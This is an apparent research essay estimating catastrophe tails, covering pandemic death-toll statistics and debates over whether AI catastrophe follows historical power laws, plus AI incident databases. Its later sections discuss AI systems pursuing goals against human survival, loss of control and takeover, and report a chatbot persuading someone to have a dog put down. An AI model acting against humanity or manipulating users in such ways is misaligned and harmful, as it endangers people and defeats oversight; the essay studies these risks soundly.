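Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputed the power law. He found that a log-normal distribution fits all 72 epidemics well, while a power law does about as well only for the 21 largest, those with more than 350,000 deaths. The fitted exponent also rose with the death threshold, as one would expect from log-normal data.

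The two fits give similar forecasts for most death tolls of practical interest, although the disagreement matters a great deal in theory because the log-normal distribution has a finite average and the fitted power law does not. If an epidemic has already killed a million people, the chance that it will kill at least 100 million is about 7.5 percent under both Corral's log-normal and Cirillo and Taleb's tail. The chances that it will kill at least a billion are about 1.2 and 1.7 percent, respectively.

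The choice of threshold matters more. When Corral fitted a power law to all epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, he got an exponent of 0.344, which would raise the two chances to about 20 and 9 percent.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, recommends relying on general statistics unless there is a real reason to think that "this one is different". It is plausible that modern medicine would reduce deaths below what the record suggests and that air travel would increase them, so a forecaster who knows only that the causes have changed cannot tell which way to adjust the estimate.

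### Letting the frequency change

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, allowed one part of the process to vary. They assembled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with known durations and death tolls for 182 of them. Their measure of size is intensity:

intensity = deaths / (world population at the start × duration in years)

The 1918 influenza killed 32 million people, a rate of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. Dividing deaths by duration makes sense for measuring the strain on hospitals, but it makes slow epidemics such as HIV/AIDS look mild, however many people they eventually kill.

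The intensities fit a single curve whose tail exponent is about 0.71. Marani and colleagues took this as evidence that the severity distribution stays the same across diseases and centuries, and assumed that it still applies today. The number of epidemics per year, by contrast, varied ninefold, so they let it change over time. If each epidemic has a chance h of reaching a given intensity and n epidemics occur in a year, then

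chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − h)^n

They averaged this over each 20-year period. Their curve gives every epidemic about a 0.35 percent chance of being at least as intense as the 1918 influenza. They calculate that such an event could be expected once in 91 years around 1918, but only once in 400 years at the 2000 to 2019 rate. The difference comes entirely from the number of epidemics, which must have dropped from about three a year to fewer than one.

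Marani and colleagues wanted to describe how diseases behave without vaccines or effective treatment, so they excluded epidemics that ended because of either, and left out everything after 1945 when they estimated severity. Their data therefore cannot be used to tell whether antibiotics and modern vaccines changed the tail of the severity distribution, and the longer interval does not measure how much medicine has reduced severity. Medicine may still have affected the number of recorded epidemics, if it now stops some outbreaks before they become large enough to record.

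Their figures for COVID-19 show how much the response can matter. Reported deaths gave an intensity of 0.33 per thousand per year, which occurs on average once in 59 years under the model. Other modelling suggested that some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine. Applied worldwide, that factor gives an intensity of 2.63, which occurs on average once in 209 years under the model. This uncontrolled version has a 38 percent chance of occurring in a hundred-year lifetime.

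Marani and colleagues also estimated that if new diseases emerged three times as often, in line with some recent trends, an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 would be expected every 127 years instead of every 400.

### Simulating the present

The other main approach starts from how diseases spread today. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter in a World Bank volume, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated outbreaks under the conditions of 2020. Their model includes travel, medical technology, preparedness and a world population of 7.8 billion. It draws each outbreak's characteristics from probability distributions and simulates how the disease spreads from region to region, producing 100,000 versions of the coming year.

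Respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year in these simulations, with influenza responsible for about two-thirds. Most years had few deaths or none. The 1.4 percent of outbreaks that killed more than 50 million people accounted for 68 percent of all deaths.

The simulated tail has a different shape from a power law. The last column of the table shows a power law with Cirillo and Taleb's exponent, set to match the simulated chance of 10 million deaths and extended to smaller and larger death tolls.

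| Deaths | Yearly chance in the simulation | Yearly chance under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | about 17% |
| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| At least 220 million | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The simulation gives a lower chance of the very largest pandemics because its tail becomes steeper. This could reflect real limits on how many people a respiratory virus can infect and kill, but it also depends on how the model represents people's behaviour. Madhav and colleagues warn that a massive pandemic might provoke an unusually strong response or cause society to collapse, and that their model may not capture either possibility.

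The stated confidence intervals also understate the total uncertainty, because they account for random variation in which simulated years were sampled but not for errors in the model. For a pandemic with a 1 percent yearly chance, the interval is 58 to 80 million deaths.

For viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, the simulated averages depend strongly on events that nobody has seen. The simulation averages 26,000 deaths a year worldwide. In sub-Saharan Africa alone, it gives a 5 percent chance each year that an epidemic with at least 28,000 deaths will start. The largest on record, in West Africa from 2013 to 2016, had about 11,000 reported deaths. If the risk had been 5 percent a year throughout 1963 to 2019, the chance of no epidemic reaching 28,000 deaths would have been about 5 percent. Either the risk has risen, the recorded death counts are far too low, or the simulation overestimates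 the risk.

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) puts expected deaths from pandemic influenza at about 720,000 a year, while Madhav and colleagues give 1.6 million. This increase reflects different methods, which can be mistaken for a change in danger, as well as any real change.

The simulations' best-known result is a 2 to 3 percent yearly chance of an event like COVID-19, a figure Madhav and colleagues already gave in the 2023 version of the chapter. The current version pairs it with COVID-19's 6.5 million reported deaths. But in the same simulations, a yearly chance of 2 to 3 percent corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths, while events above 8 million deaths have a 4.5 percent chance. The 2 to 3 percent figure therefore makes sense only if COVID-19's real toll was several times the reported one.

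The three studies handle the changes since 1918 so differently that their forecasts are hard to compare.

| Study | Population growth | Modern medicine | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | Raw tolls, repeated with tolls rescaled to today's population | Pooled with earlier periods | None |
| Marani and colleagues | Deaths divided by world population and duration | Excluded from the estimate of severity | Frequency varies, severity does not |
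| Madhav and colleagues | Population of 2020 | Part of the simulation | None, since every simulation represents the coming year |

All three leave out risks that could matter. Madhav and colleagues exclude laboratory accidents, deliberate releases and diseases unknown to science, and they note that HIV would once have belonged to the last group. They therefore regard their figures as a lower bound, but these exclusions would not offset an overestimate elsewhere in the model.

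### Whether outbreaks are becoming more common

Most modern epidemics began with a spillover, the passage of a pathogen from animals to people. In 2008, Kate Jones and colleagues reported that new infectious diseases had been emerging more often. But doctors have also become better at finding them. A laboratory today could identify the virus behind a small, remote outbreak that might have gone unnoticed in 1960. Jones and colleagues adjusted for this with a proxy for reporting effort, because no direct measure exists.

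Meadows, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Historical trends demonstrate a pattern of increasingly frequent and severe spillover events*, tried to reduce the effect of changes in surveillance by excluding influenza, diseases carried by insects, viruses that infect people every year and viruses with fewer than 50 known deaths. Surveillance of these had probably changed most. This left Ebola, Marburg, SARS, Nipah and Machupo viruses, which caused 75 outbreaks and 17,232 deaths between 1963 and 2019.

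The number of outbreaks rose by 5.0 percent a year and the number of deaths by 8.7 percent. If both trends continued, these viruses would cause about four times as many outbreaks and twelve times as many deaths in 2050 as in 2020.

The evidence that outbreaks became more frequent is better than the evidence that they became more severe. The fitted trends imply that deaths per outbreak rose by about 3.5 percent a year, but the West African Ebola epidemic caused roughly two-thirds of all the deaths. Without it, total deaths rose by 5.1 percent a year, almost as fast as the number of outbreaks, so deaths per outbreak hardly changed. When severity has a heavy tail, a single large event near the end of the record can easily create an apparent trend.

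Better detection could still explain part of the rise in frequency. Scientists first identified Ebola in 1976 and Nipah in 1999, and an earlier outbreak of either would probably have been recorded under another name or not at all. The exclusion rules do not remove this problem, because they select viruses by what we know about them now.

*Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* (2026) reports a similar increase of 5.3 percent a year over the past decade, but this is weak confirmation. The review misstates the earlier sample as 3,998 events between 1940 and 2021. It also suggests that deaths rose faster than outbreaks because detection of small outbreaks improved, but better detection would raise the count of outbreaks much more than the count of deaths.

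If medicine and surveillance stop a larger share of outbreaks early, the number of large outbreaks can fall even as spillovers increase. Grilo (2024), in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction*, found a downward trend in the logarithm of yearly epidemic deaths as a share of world population, which suggests that typical years have improved. But he also found that the worst epidemics, those killing at least 0.1 percent of humanity in a year, account for 94 percent of the expected damage, and the trend in typical years is weak evidence about how those have changed.

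### How travel could spread protection

More frequent travel could make pandemics less severe, contrary to the usual assumption. *Increased frequency of travel in the presence of cross-immunity* (Thompson, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) describes one way this could happen. Infection with one strain of a virus can give partial protection against related strains, known as cross-immunity. In the paper's mathematical model, a mild strain spreads between several populations and a more dangerous one follows. Frequent travel carries the mild strain to more places, so more people have some protection when the dangerous strain arrives.

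A simplified calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose each person infected with the dangerous strain would infect R others on average. In a standard model of early spread, one arriving case starts a major epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R if R is above 1. With m independent arrivals, the chance is

1 − (1/R)^m

Travel lowers R by spreading immunity but raises m by bringing in more cases. In the following example, R is 1.8 without immunity, and frequent travel means that half the population has already had the mild strain.

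| Situation | R | Arriving cases | Chance of a major epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little travel, no immunity | 1.8 | 1 | 44% |
| Frequent travel, mild strain gives 50% protection | 1.35 | 10 | 95% |
| Frequent travel, mild strain gives 90% protection | 0.99 | 10 | practically zero |

Strong protection prevents the epidemic by pushing R below 1. Weak protection is not enough to prevent it here, because ten arrivals give the dangerous strain ten chances to spread, but it can still make the epidemic smaller.

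Robin Thompson and colleagues suggest that cross-immunity may have helped to prevent another influenza pandemic as severe as that of 1918. Their model shows that this is possible, but antibiotics, chance and other explanations would also account for the absence of such a pandemic. Thompson limited the argument to related pathogens. In The Daily Beast's *Stuck on a plane beside a sick person*, he said that travel has almost certainly increased the risk from pathogens unlike any seen before.

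Singer and colleagues likewise point out that a new pathogen is less likely than one with a history of infecting humans to encounter people with partial immunity. In *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments* (Singer, Thompson and Bonsall, 2021), they show that the projected effect of travel also depends on what counts as a pandemic. If travel spreads a disease more widely but makes it less deadly, pandemic risk could rise under a definition based on the number of regions affected but fall under one based on deaths.

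Existing immunity may also be too rare to make much difference. *Age-specific contacts and travel patterns in the spatial spread of 2009 H1N1* modelled an influenza pandemic in which some older people were already immune. The model assumed that 9.6 percent of adults were immune in Europe and 4.4 percent in Mexico. Immunity made global spread somewhat less likely under European conditions but had very little effect under Mexican ones.

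A seasonal influenza vaccine could leave people more vulnerable to a pandemic strain if it prevents infections that would have given broader protection, as *Intermediate levels of vaccination coverage may minimize seasonal influenza outbreaks* suggests. *The Possible Impact of Vaccination for Seasonal Influenza* finds that vaccination can reduce the chance of a pandemic if the vaccine protects against the new strain at least as well as a previous infection does. The papers' models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about cross-immunity, which would have to be measured for each vaccine and strain.

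### Comparing 1918 with COVID-19

The 1918 influenza killed a much larger share of humanity than COVID-19, but how much larger depends on which estimates are compared. The WHO estimates that there were 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is 2.7 times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries reported in those years. Excess deaths are the deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. They include people who died of COVID-19 without a diagnosis and people who died because hospitals were full, minus deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as those from traffic accidents.

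| | 1918 influenza | COVID-19, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 32 million (range 20 to 100 million) | 14.8 million excess deaths |
| Share of world population | 1.7% (range 1.1 to 5.3%) | 0.19% |
| Deaths per thousand people per year | 5.7 | 0.95 |

On the middle estimate, the 1918 influenza killed about nine times as large a share of the world's population as COVID-19 did in its first two years. Madhav and colleagues call the difference "orders of magnitude", but they compare a high estimate for 1918 (up to 5 percent) with only the reported deaths from COVID-19 (0.08 percent).

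The two-year figure also omits later deaths. Reported deaths have since passed 7 million, according to *The urgency of addressing zoonotic diseases surveillance*. If the ratio of excess to reported deaths had stayed the same, the total would be about 19 million, or 0.24 percent of the world's population, and the gap would shrink to a factor of seven. That assumption is rough because testing, immunity and reporting all changed after 2021.

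A heavy-tailed process would often produce two pandemics of very different sizes, so this gap could have arisen without any improvement in medicine. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 0.62, two pandemics have about a 26 percent chance of differing in size at least ninefold. The chance of a difference at least as large as the roughly 60-fold one in Madhav and colleagues' comparison is about 8 percent.

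The 1918 and COVID-19 pandemics also differed in ways unrelated to medical progress. The 1918 virus was an influenza that killed many young adults, while COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus that mainly killed older people. Older people made up a larger share of the world's population in 2020, which increased deaths from COVID-19. In 1918, the First World War crowded soldiers into camps and troopships. To isolate the effect of medicine, we would need to know how many people COVID-19 would have killed if hospitals were still like those of 1918, or how many the 1918 virus would kill today.

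Comparing places during one pandemic gives better evidence about the response than comparing different pandemics, because the disease is nearly the same everywhere. In 2020 and 2021, excess deaths reached 59 per 10,000 people in central and eastern Europe, compared with 18 in the North Atlantic region. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected. Differences in age, health and wealth explain some of this variation, but these three countries also kept infections low until many people had been vaccinated. China also had fewer deaths than expected, but its excess mortality rose sharply in December 2022 after the government ended its controls, so the controls had only delayed some deaths.

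## Arguments over whether AI harm comes from a new process

There is no record of mass deaths from AI to test for a change, so the dispute over whether AI harm would come from a new process is mostly about which past events AI resembles, and in what respects. Some forecasters think the resemblance is close enough for the old statistics to apply. Others expect a complete break from past patterns once AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything. A few think no past events are similar enough to give a usable number.

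### The case for continuity

Vasco Grilo, whose estimates for war and epidemics appear above, argues that technologies that increase the capacity to cause harm usually come with a greater capacity to prevent it, so a forecaster who considers only the weapons will overestimate the danger. Military power has grown enormously since 1400, yet Grilo sees no clear trend in the share of humanity killed in conflicts. He adds that destructive capacity can also shrink, citing an estimate that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89 percent since its peak in 1962.

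In the growth-and-stopping model, this would mean that the stopping rate rises along with the growth rate, so the tail exponent stays the same. The history of war is decent evidence for this when people who want to survive control the technology on both sides. It is weaker evidence about an AI system that acts against humanity.

One critic pointed out that Grilo's method, applied to asteroid deaths over the past 200 years, would make an impact that kills a billion people look almost impossible, so forecasters would have to reject the extrapolation based on other evidence. Grilo replied that extrapolations become less reliable further from the data. The worst year of war since 1816 killed about 0.3 percent of humanity, which is a factor of about 330 from extinction, while asteroid deaths are a factor of at least ten million from it. This is a fair defence of his estimates for war, but recorded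 deaths from AI, like those from asteroids, are much further from extinction.

Grilo uses past wars and terrorist attacks to argue that an AI-assisted war or terrorist attack will not wipe out humanity. But he thinks the arrival of a new species is a better comparison for advanced AI itself, and he regards natural selection that favours AI over humans as the greatest risk.

Jacob Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, also starts from history but reaches a more worrying conclusion. He lists 17 events that each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population in less than a decade. Eleven have occurred since 1500, a rate of about 2 percent per year. He finds that the frequency of such events is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed, which means a tail exponent of about 1. A catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent should then have a 0.2 percent chance of occurring each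 year, or about 5 percent over 25 years.

That last figure depends heavily on which centuries are used to estimate the tail. The only two events on the list that killed at least 10 percent, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, happened before 1500. The table uses the same rate of 11 events since 1500, with the exponent recalculated from his list.

| Source of the tail exponent | Tail exponent | Average time between catastrophes that kill at least 10% |
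|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's approximation | 1.0 | 500 years |
| All 17 events | 1.4 | 1,100 years |
| The 11 events since 1500 | 2.7 | 22,000 years |

The last row probably makes the tail too thin, partly because of the ten-year limit. The list includes two epidemics in sixteenth-century Mexico but not the overall population collapse across the Americas, a loss of about a tenth of humanity. Still, a forecaster who takes the rate from one period and the tail from another assumes stationarity across both.

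Steinhardt's argument about causes doesn't depend on these numbers. He thinks a technology's newness alone should hardly change the estimate, because people have invented many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. He gives more weight to whether the technology resembles past causes of such catastrophes. Those either began on a large scale, as droughts do, or had a way to reach it. Diseases copy themselves and armies coordinate large groups of people, and AI systems could do both.

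Steinhardt also looks at the extinction of other species. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, North America lost 66 percent of its mammal species, while southern Africa and Arabia lost only 5 percent. Humans evolved in Africa, so the animals there had time to adapt to them. He adds that a predator or disease seldom wipes out a species it depends on, because its own numbers fall first. An AI system would face a similar limit if it needed people to run power stations, but not otherwise.

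He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5 percent chance over 25 years. This is his judgement, informed by the comparison but not calculated from the historical record. His view shows that someone can believe that causes recur without believing that the old rate will continue.

### All or nothing

The writer Michael Dickens rejects the historical tail altogether for superintelligent AI. In an online exchange with Grilo, he gave off-the-cuff estimates of a 30 percent chance that AI causes human extinction and perhaps a 20 percent chance that superintelligent AI arrives within ten years. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6 percent chance of extinction within ten years and compared it with the tail for wars.

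Grilo used a tail index of 1.60, which gives an event a 2.5 percent chance of being ten times as large. If the chance of losing everyone is 6 percent, the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity should then be

0.06 / 10^−1.60 ≈ 2.39

or 239 percent. No probability can exceed 100 percent, so Grilo suspected that Dickens's estimate was far too high.

Dickens replied that superintelligent AI would probably kill either everyone or no one, so its death toll would not follow a power law. He did not question the 1.60, but he thought power laws suit collections of many different events, such as deaths from all causes, better than a single event like this one. This is reasonable because a pool of unrelated causes can produce a power law that none of them follows alone.

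But the 1.60 is a density exponent, by the definition in the review it comes from. It is the mean of estimates from six papers and one book, which range from 1.35 to 1.74. Subtracting one gives a tail exponent of 0.60, close to Clauset's 0.53 for interstate wars. The corrected calculation is

0.06 / 10^−0.60 ≈ 0.24

A 24 percent chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity within ten years is alarming, but it is not impossible.

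Bear Braumoeller's figures for war provide a check. He estimated that a war has a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as deadly as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. With 16.6 million battle deaths in the Second World War, the second size is about 240 times the first. The tail exponent is then

ln(0.005 / 0.0003) / ln(240) ≈ 0.51

If it were really 1.60, the chance of 8 billion deaths would be less than one in a million.

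### What the correction leaves in dispute

Dickens put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of the population, but not everyone, at roughly one in a thousand over the ten years. With a tail exponent of 0.60, the chance of losing between a tenth of the population and everyone would be about 18 percent. That is about 180 times Dickens's estimate, even though both start from the same chance of extinction.

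The correction also does not make Dickens's 6 percent fit comfortably with a power law for smaller disasters. Anyone who accepted both would have to expect nearly four AI disasters within ten years that each killed at least 8 million people, and about 15 that each killed at least 800,000. Neither Dickens nor Grilo has to expect this many, because Dickens rejects the power law and Grilo rejects the 6 percent.

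But the lower exponent also creates a problem for Grilo, who puts the chance of extinction within ten years, from any cause, below one in a million. A tail exponent of 0.60 would then limit the chance of an AI disaster with at least 8,000 deaths to about 0.4 percent. Someone who thought such a disaster had a 5 percent chance would have to put the chance of extinction at about 1 in 80,000, more than ten times Grilo's upper limit.

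Grilo answers that real tails become steeper at the largest sizes because no event can kill more people than are alive. But that limit alone changes little below the very largest death tolls, so the tail would have to start steepening at much smaller death tolls to lower the estimate much.

Dickens also objected that uncertainty about the tail exponent should raise the estimate. For example, if the exponent is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, the chance that a disaster with 8,000 deaths would grow a millionfold is 1 in 1,000 at 0.5 and about 1 in 16,000 at 0.7. The average of the two chances is about twice the chance at 0.6, because nearly all of it comes from the heavier tail at 0.5.

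### How forecasters expect AI disasters to end

Forecasts for several kinds of catastrophe show whether people expect AI catastrophes to differ from the others. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", who have strong records on short-range questions. Rose Hadshar reports their median estimates of the chance that, by 2100, more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, and of the chance that fewer than 5,000 people remain. Dividing the second estimate by the first roughly shows how often they expect a catastrophe to lead to extinction.

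| Cause and forecasters | Over 10% die | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens, according to superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens, according to superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

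The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely to end in extinction as a nuclear one. Neither they nor the AI experts came close to Dickens's view, under which about 98 percent of AI catastrophes would be extinctions. The AI experts' forecasts put that share at 25 percent, which happens to match a power law with a tail exponent of 0.60. The two groups' shares are approximate, because each is a ratio of two medians and need not match any forecaster's belief.

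Forecasters on Metaculus, which pools public predictions, were closer to Dickens. In late 2024 they gave an AI catastrophe a 65 percent chance of killing at least 95 percent of humanity, compared with 8 percent for a biological one. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) used earlier Metaculus forecasts, which gave AI a 7.2 percent chance of causing a population loss above 95 percent this century and a 2.4 percent chance of causing one between 10 and 95 percent. For nuclear war and synthetic biology, the smaller losses were at least ten times as likely as the larger ones.

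Grilo noticed that the forecasts were inconsistent, since they gave a lower chance of losing 95 percent of humanity from any cause (4.2 percent) than from AI alone. His own estimates also depend heavily on which forecasts he starts from. Using the forecasts of large AI catastrophes, he calculated a 2.84 percent chance of extinction. He later fitted a power law to Metaculus forecasts of small AI catastrophes and got a 0.004 percent chance of extinction through an AI malfunction before 2100. The two figures don't cover exactly the same risk, but most of the 700-fold difference probably comes from the method, because only the first method allows AI catastrophes to cluster at the very top of the scale.

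### The search for a reference class

A reference class is the set of past events that a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of a new one. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff tried several reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses human abilities. For each class, the table gives his weighted average for the chance of extinction over 50 years, a reason to use the class, and a reason not to.

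| Reference class | Average estimate | Reason for | Reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable newcomer | 6.7% | Many arguments about AI already rely on this comparison | AI would not kill by the same means as predators and diseases |
| Earlier inventions that could have seemed threatening | 3.9% | AI clearly belongs to the class | No invention has caused extinction, so the starting assumption largely determines the answer |
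| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | Data are available | A faulty car is very unlike an AI system with harmful goals |
| Present AI systems | 0.07% | The technology is similar | There are too few deaths to fit a distribution |
| Other proposed extinction threats | 0.005% | Extinction is difficult whatever the cause | Asteroids and supernovae do not pursue goals |

The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets chances of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

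The estimate from earlier inventions shows how much a starting assumption can matter. He begins with a standard neutral distribution for an unknown probability, the Jeffreys prior. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

1 / (2n + 2)

With nine inventions, the estimate is 5 percent. A uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, gives 1 / (n + 2) for n inventions, or about 9 percent from the same history.

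The choice of comparison also matters within a class. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans reached them. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the others, so the average for a great ape is about 6 percent. Across some 450 primate species, the average is 0.1 percent. Choosing among these figures requires knowing whether AGI is more like humans or like a typical primate, which the reference class was supposed to help determine.

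Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can always respond with another comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. He gives the most weight to species, followed by other extinction threats. He also thinks the low estimates for other threats probably understate the risk from AGI, since killing everyone is hard to do by accident but easier to do on purpose.

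In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of existential risk from AI. They argue that a forecast based on past events is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced those events and the process behind the event being forecast. The similarity is very close for coin tosses, close enough for car insurance, and weaker in international politics. They think it is much weaker still for extinction from AI. They say that animal extinctions and industrial accidents provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

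They make an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones because physics relates an asteroid's size to the energy of its impact and to how often such impacts occur. This also answers the asteroid objection to Grilo's method. The record of asteroid deaths is nearly useless, but the record of impacts works because scientists understand the process behind them, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

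A good track record would not solve the problem either, because a forecaster who greatly exaggerates tiny risks can look just as skilled as one who does not. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly, while the other never reports less than 1 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the exact forecaster would score higher, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

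This is a strong argument against trusting any single number, but it is less convincing as a case that reference classes contain no information, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe similarity as a matter of degree. Their objection is also strongest for the steps they name, building superintelligence and losing control of it. If someone used AI to design a virus, the history of epidemics would still help estimate how it might spread.

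### A threshold instead of a trend

Large harms can also be unlike small ones even when the underlying rules stay the same. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a simple model of this. A quantity c, such as the computing power given to an AI system or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards, varies at random. The system stays safe and the damage is zero as long as c is below a threshold c₀. Above the threshold, the system jumps to a different state, and the damage Y depends on the overshoot, c − c₀.

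Perrier's theorem assumes that damage grows without limit as c approaches the threshold from above. Suppose, for example, that damage is 1 divided by the overshoot. It then exceeds y only when the overshoot is less than 1/y, so for large y

P(Y > y) ≈ f / y

where f is the probability density of c just above the threshold. This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1, and it holds for almost any distribution of c. The theorem itself gets the direction of this condition wrong, because it equates large damage with an overshoot *above* a small amount. The assumption is also hard to believe, since it means that a system barely over the threshold does the most harm.

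The paper's worked example uses the opposite relation, in which damage grows with the square root of the overshoot. Damage then exceeds y when the overshoot is greater than y². If overshoots have an exponential distribution, the tail of the damage is very thin. If they follow a power law with tail exponent k, damage follows one with exponent 2k, so its tail is thinner than theirs. In this example, crossing a threshold therefore produces heavy-tailed damage only if the overshoots are already heavy-tailed.

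The model is still relevant to the dispute between Grilo and Dickens. As long as c stays below the threshold, a record of any length contains no harm and gives no information about the damage above the threshold. This resembles Dickens's gap between nothing and disaster, but the model allows a range of outcomes once c crosses the threshold. The process can even be stationary throughout.

### Speeding up old causes or adding a new one

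Much of this disagreement arises because "AI catastrophe" covers two kinds of event. AI could speed up an existing cause, for example by helping someone design a pathogen or by making a war escalate faster. People would still die from infection or weapons, so a forecaster could keep much of the historical record and adjust the parts that AI affects. Grilo's argument is strongest for these events, because doctors and defending armies would have AI too. Dickens's all-or-nothing view hardly applies to them. One of the few ways Dickens could imagine AI killing a tenth of humanity was a country giving an AI system control of its nuclear weapons.

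AI could also be an independent cause, if a system pursued goals that conflicted with human survival. For this case, even Grilo uses the arrival of new species as the historical comparison instead of wars. The system might still use familiar weapons, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament mentioned biological and nuclear weapons as ways an AI system could kill. But a system trying to kill everyone could release a second pathogen if the first failed. The size of a single epidemic would then be a poor guide to the total death toll, as it was in the Americas after 1492.

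The positions also lead to different predictions. If the tail of war, with an exponent of 0.60, extends to AI, the first AI disaster to kill at least 10,000 people has a 1.6 percent chance of killing 10 million or more. A first disaster that large would be strong evidence against extending the tail of war to AI. So would a long period in which harm from AI kept growing faster than the defences against it.

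Steinhardt's account would be hard to defend if an AI accident killed 1 percent of humanity without starting on a large scale, copying itself or coordinating many actors. It would also lose support if AI systems copied themselves and coordinated widely for decades and catastrophes became no more common. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider their position if forecasters repeatedly used reference classes to predict new kinds of AI harm accurately, although success with common harms would be little evidence about extinction. Perrier's model can't be tested against observations until someone specifies what c measures and where its threshold lies.

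Dickens's view rules out a superintelligent AI killing a billion people and then being stopped, but it allows for weaker systems causing smaller disasters or none at all. Ten years without a serious AI accident should therefore lower the estimated risk of a large disaster for anyone who extrapolates from small disasters to large ones, but it would barely change the estimate of someone who shares Dickens's view.

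## Comparing AI incidents with earlier harms

Several public databases list incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. These incidents are too small to settle whether an AI catastrophe would come from a new process, but they could show whether AI makes a familiar kind of harm more frequent or gives it a heavier tail. Whether they can show this depends on what each database counts as an incident, how it records the size of the harm and which harms it misses.

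### What the databases count

Contributors to the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, submit mostly news articles, which human editors review. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that the database has no strict definition of harm and accepts an event if someone can make a "plausible argument" that harm occurred.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that gathers news automatically and uses language models to sort it. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it has the same gaps in coverage. The totals below come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), except those for the MIT tracker, which come from *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional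 Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026).

| Record | What counts | Entries in 2026 | How it records severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system | 1,460 incidents | Written descriptions and curators' ratings |
| OECD monitor | Harm that an AI system caused directly or indirectly, with events that could plausibly lead to harm listed as "hazards" | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Type of harm, such as death or injury |
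| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | 1,498 incidents | Ratings from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm |

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass to enter an AI incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If each of these six filters let through half of the harms that reached it, only one in 64 would enter the database. A fatal crash involving a driverless car will probably pass them all, but the harm from a credit-scoring system that wrongly penalises certain neighbourhoods in a non-English-speaking country may never be noticed.

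Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) say in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that harm that builds up slowly is also likely to be missing, because the databases they used define an incident as a single event. They studied 499 incidents and assumed the worst when a report did not establish whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake. Assuming the worst makes sense for listing possible harms, but it would bias an estimate of severity upward.

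### Why severity ratings cannot give a tail exponent

Giudici and colleagues published their analysis of the MIT data in September 2026. Each of the 1,498 incidents has ratings for ten types of harm, including physical, financial and environmental. Each type has three ratings, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, for a total of 44,940. The incidents have very different causes, with 567 involving malicious actors and 314 involving failures or limitations of AI systems.

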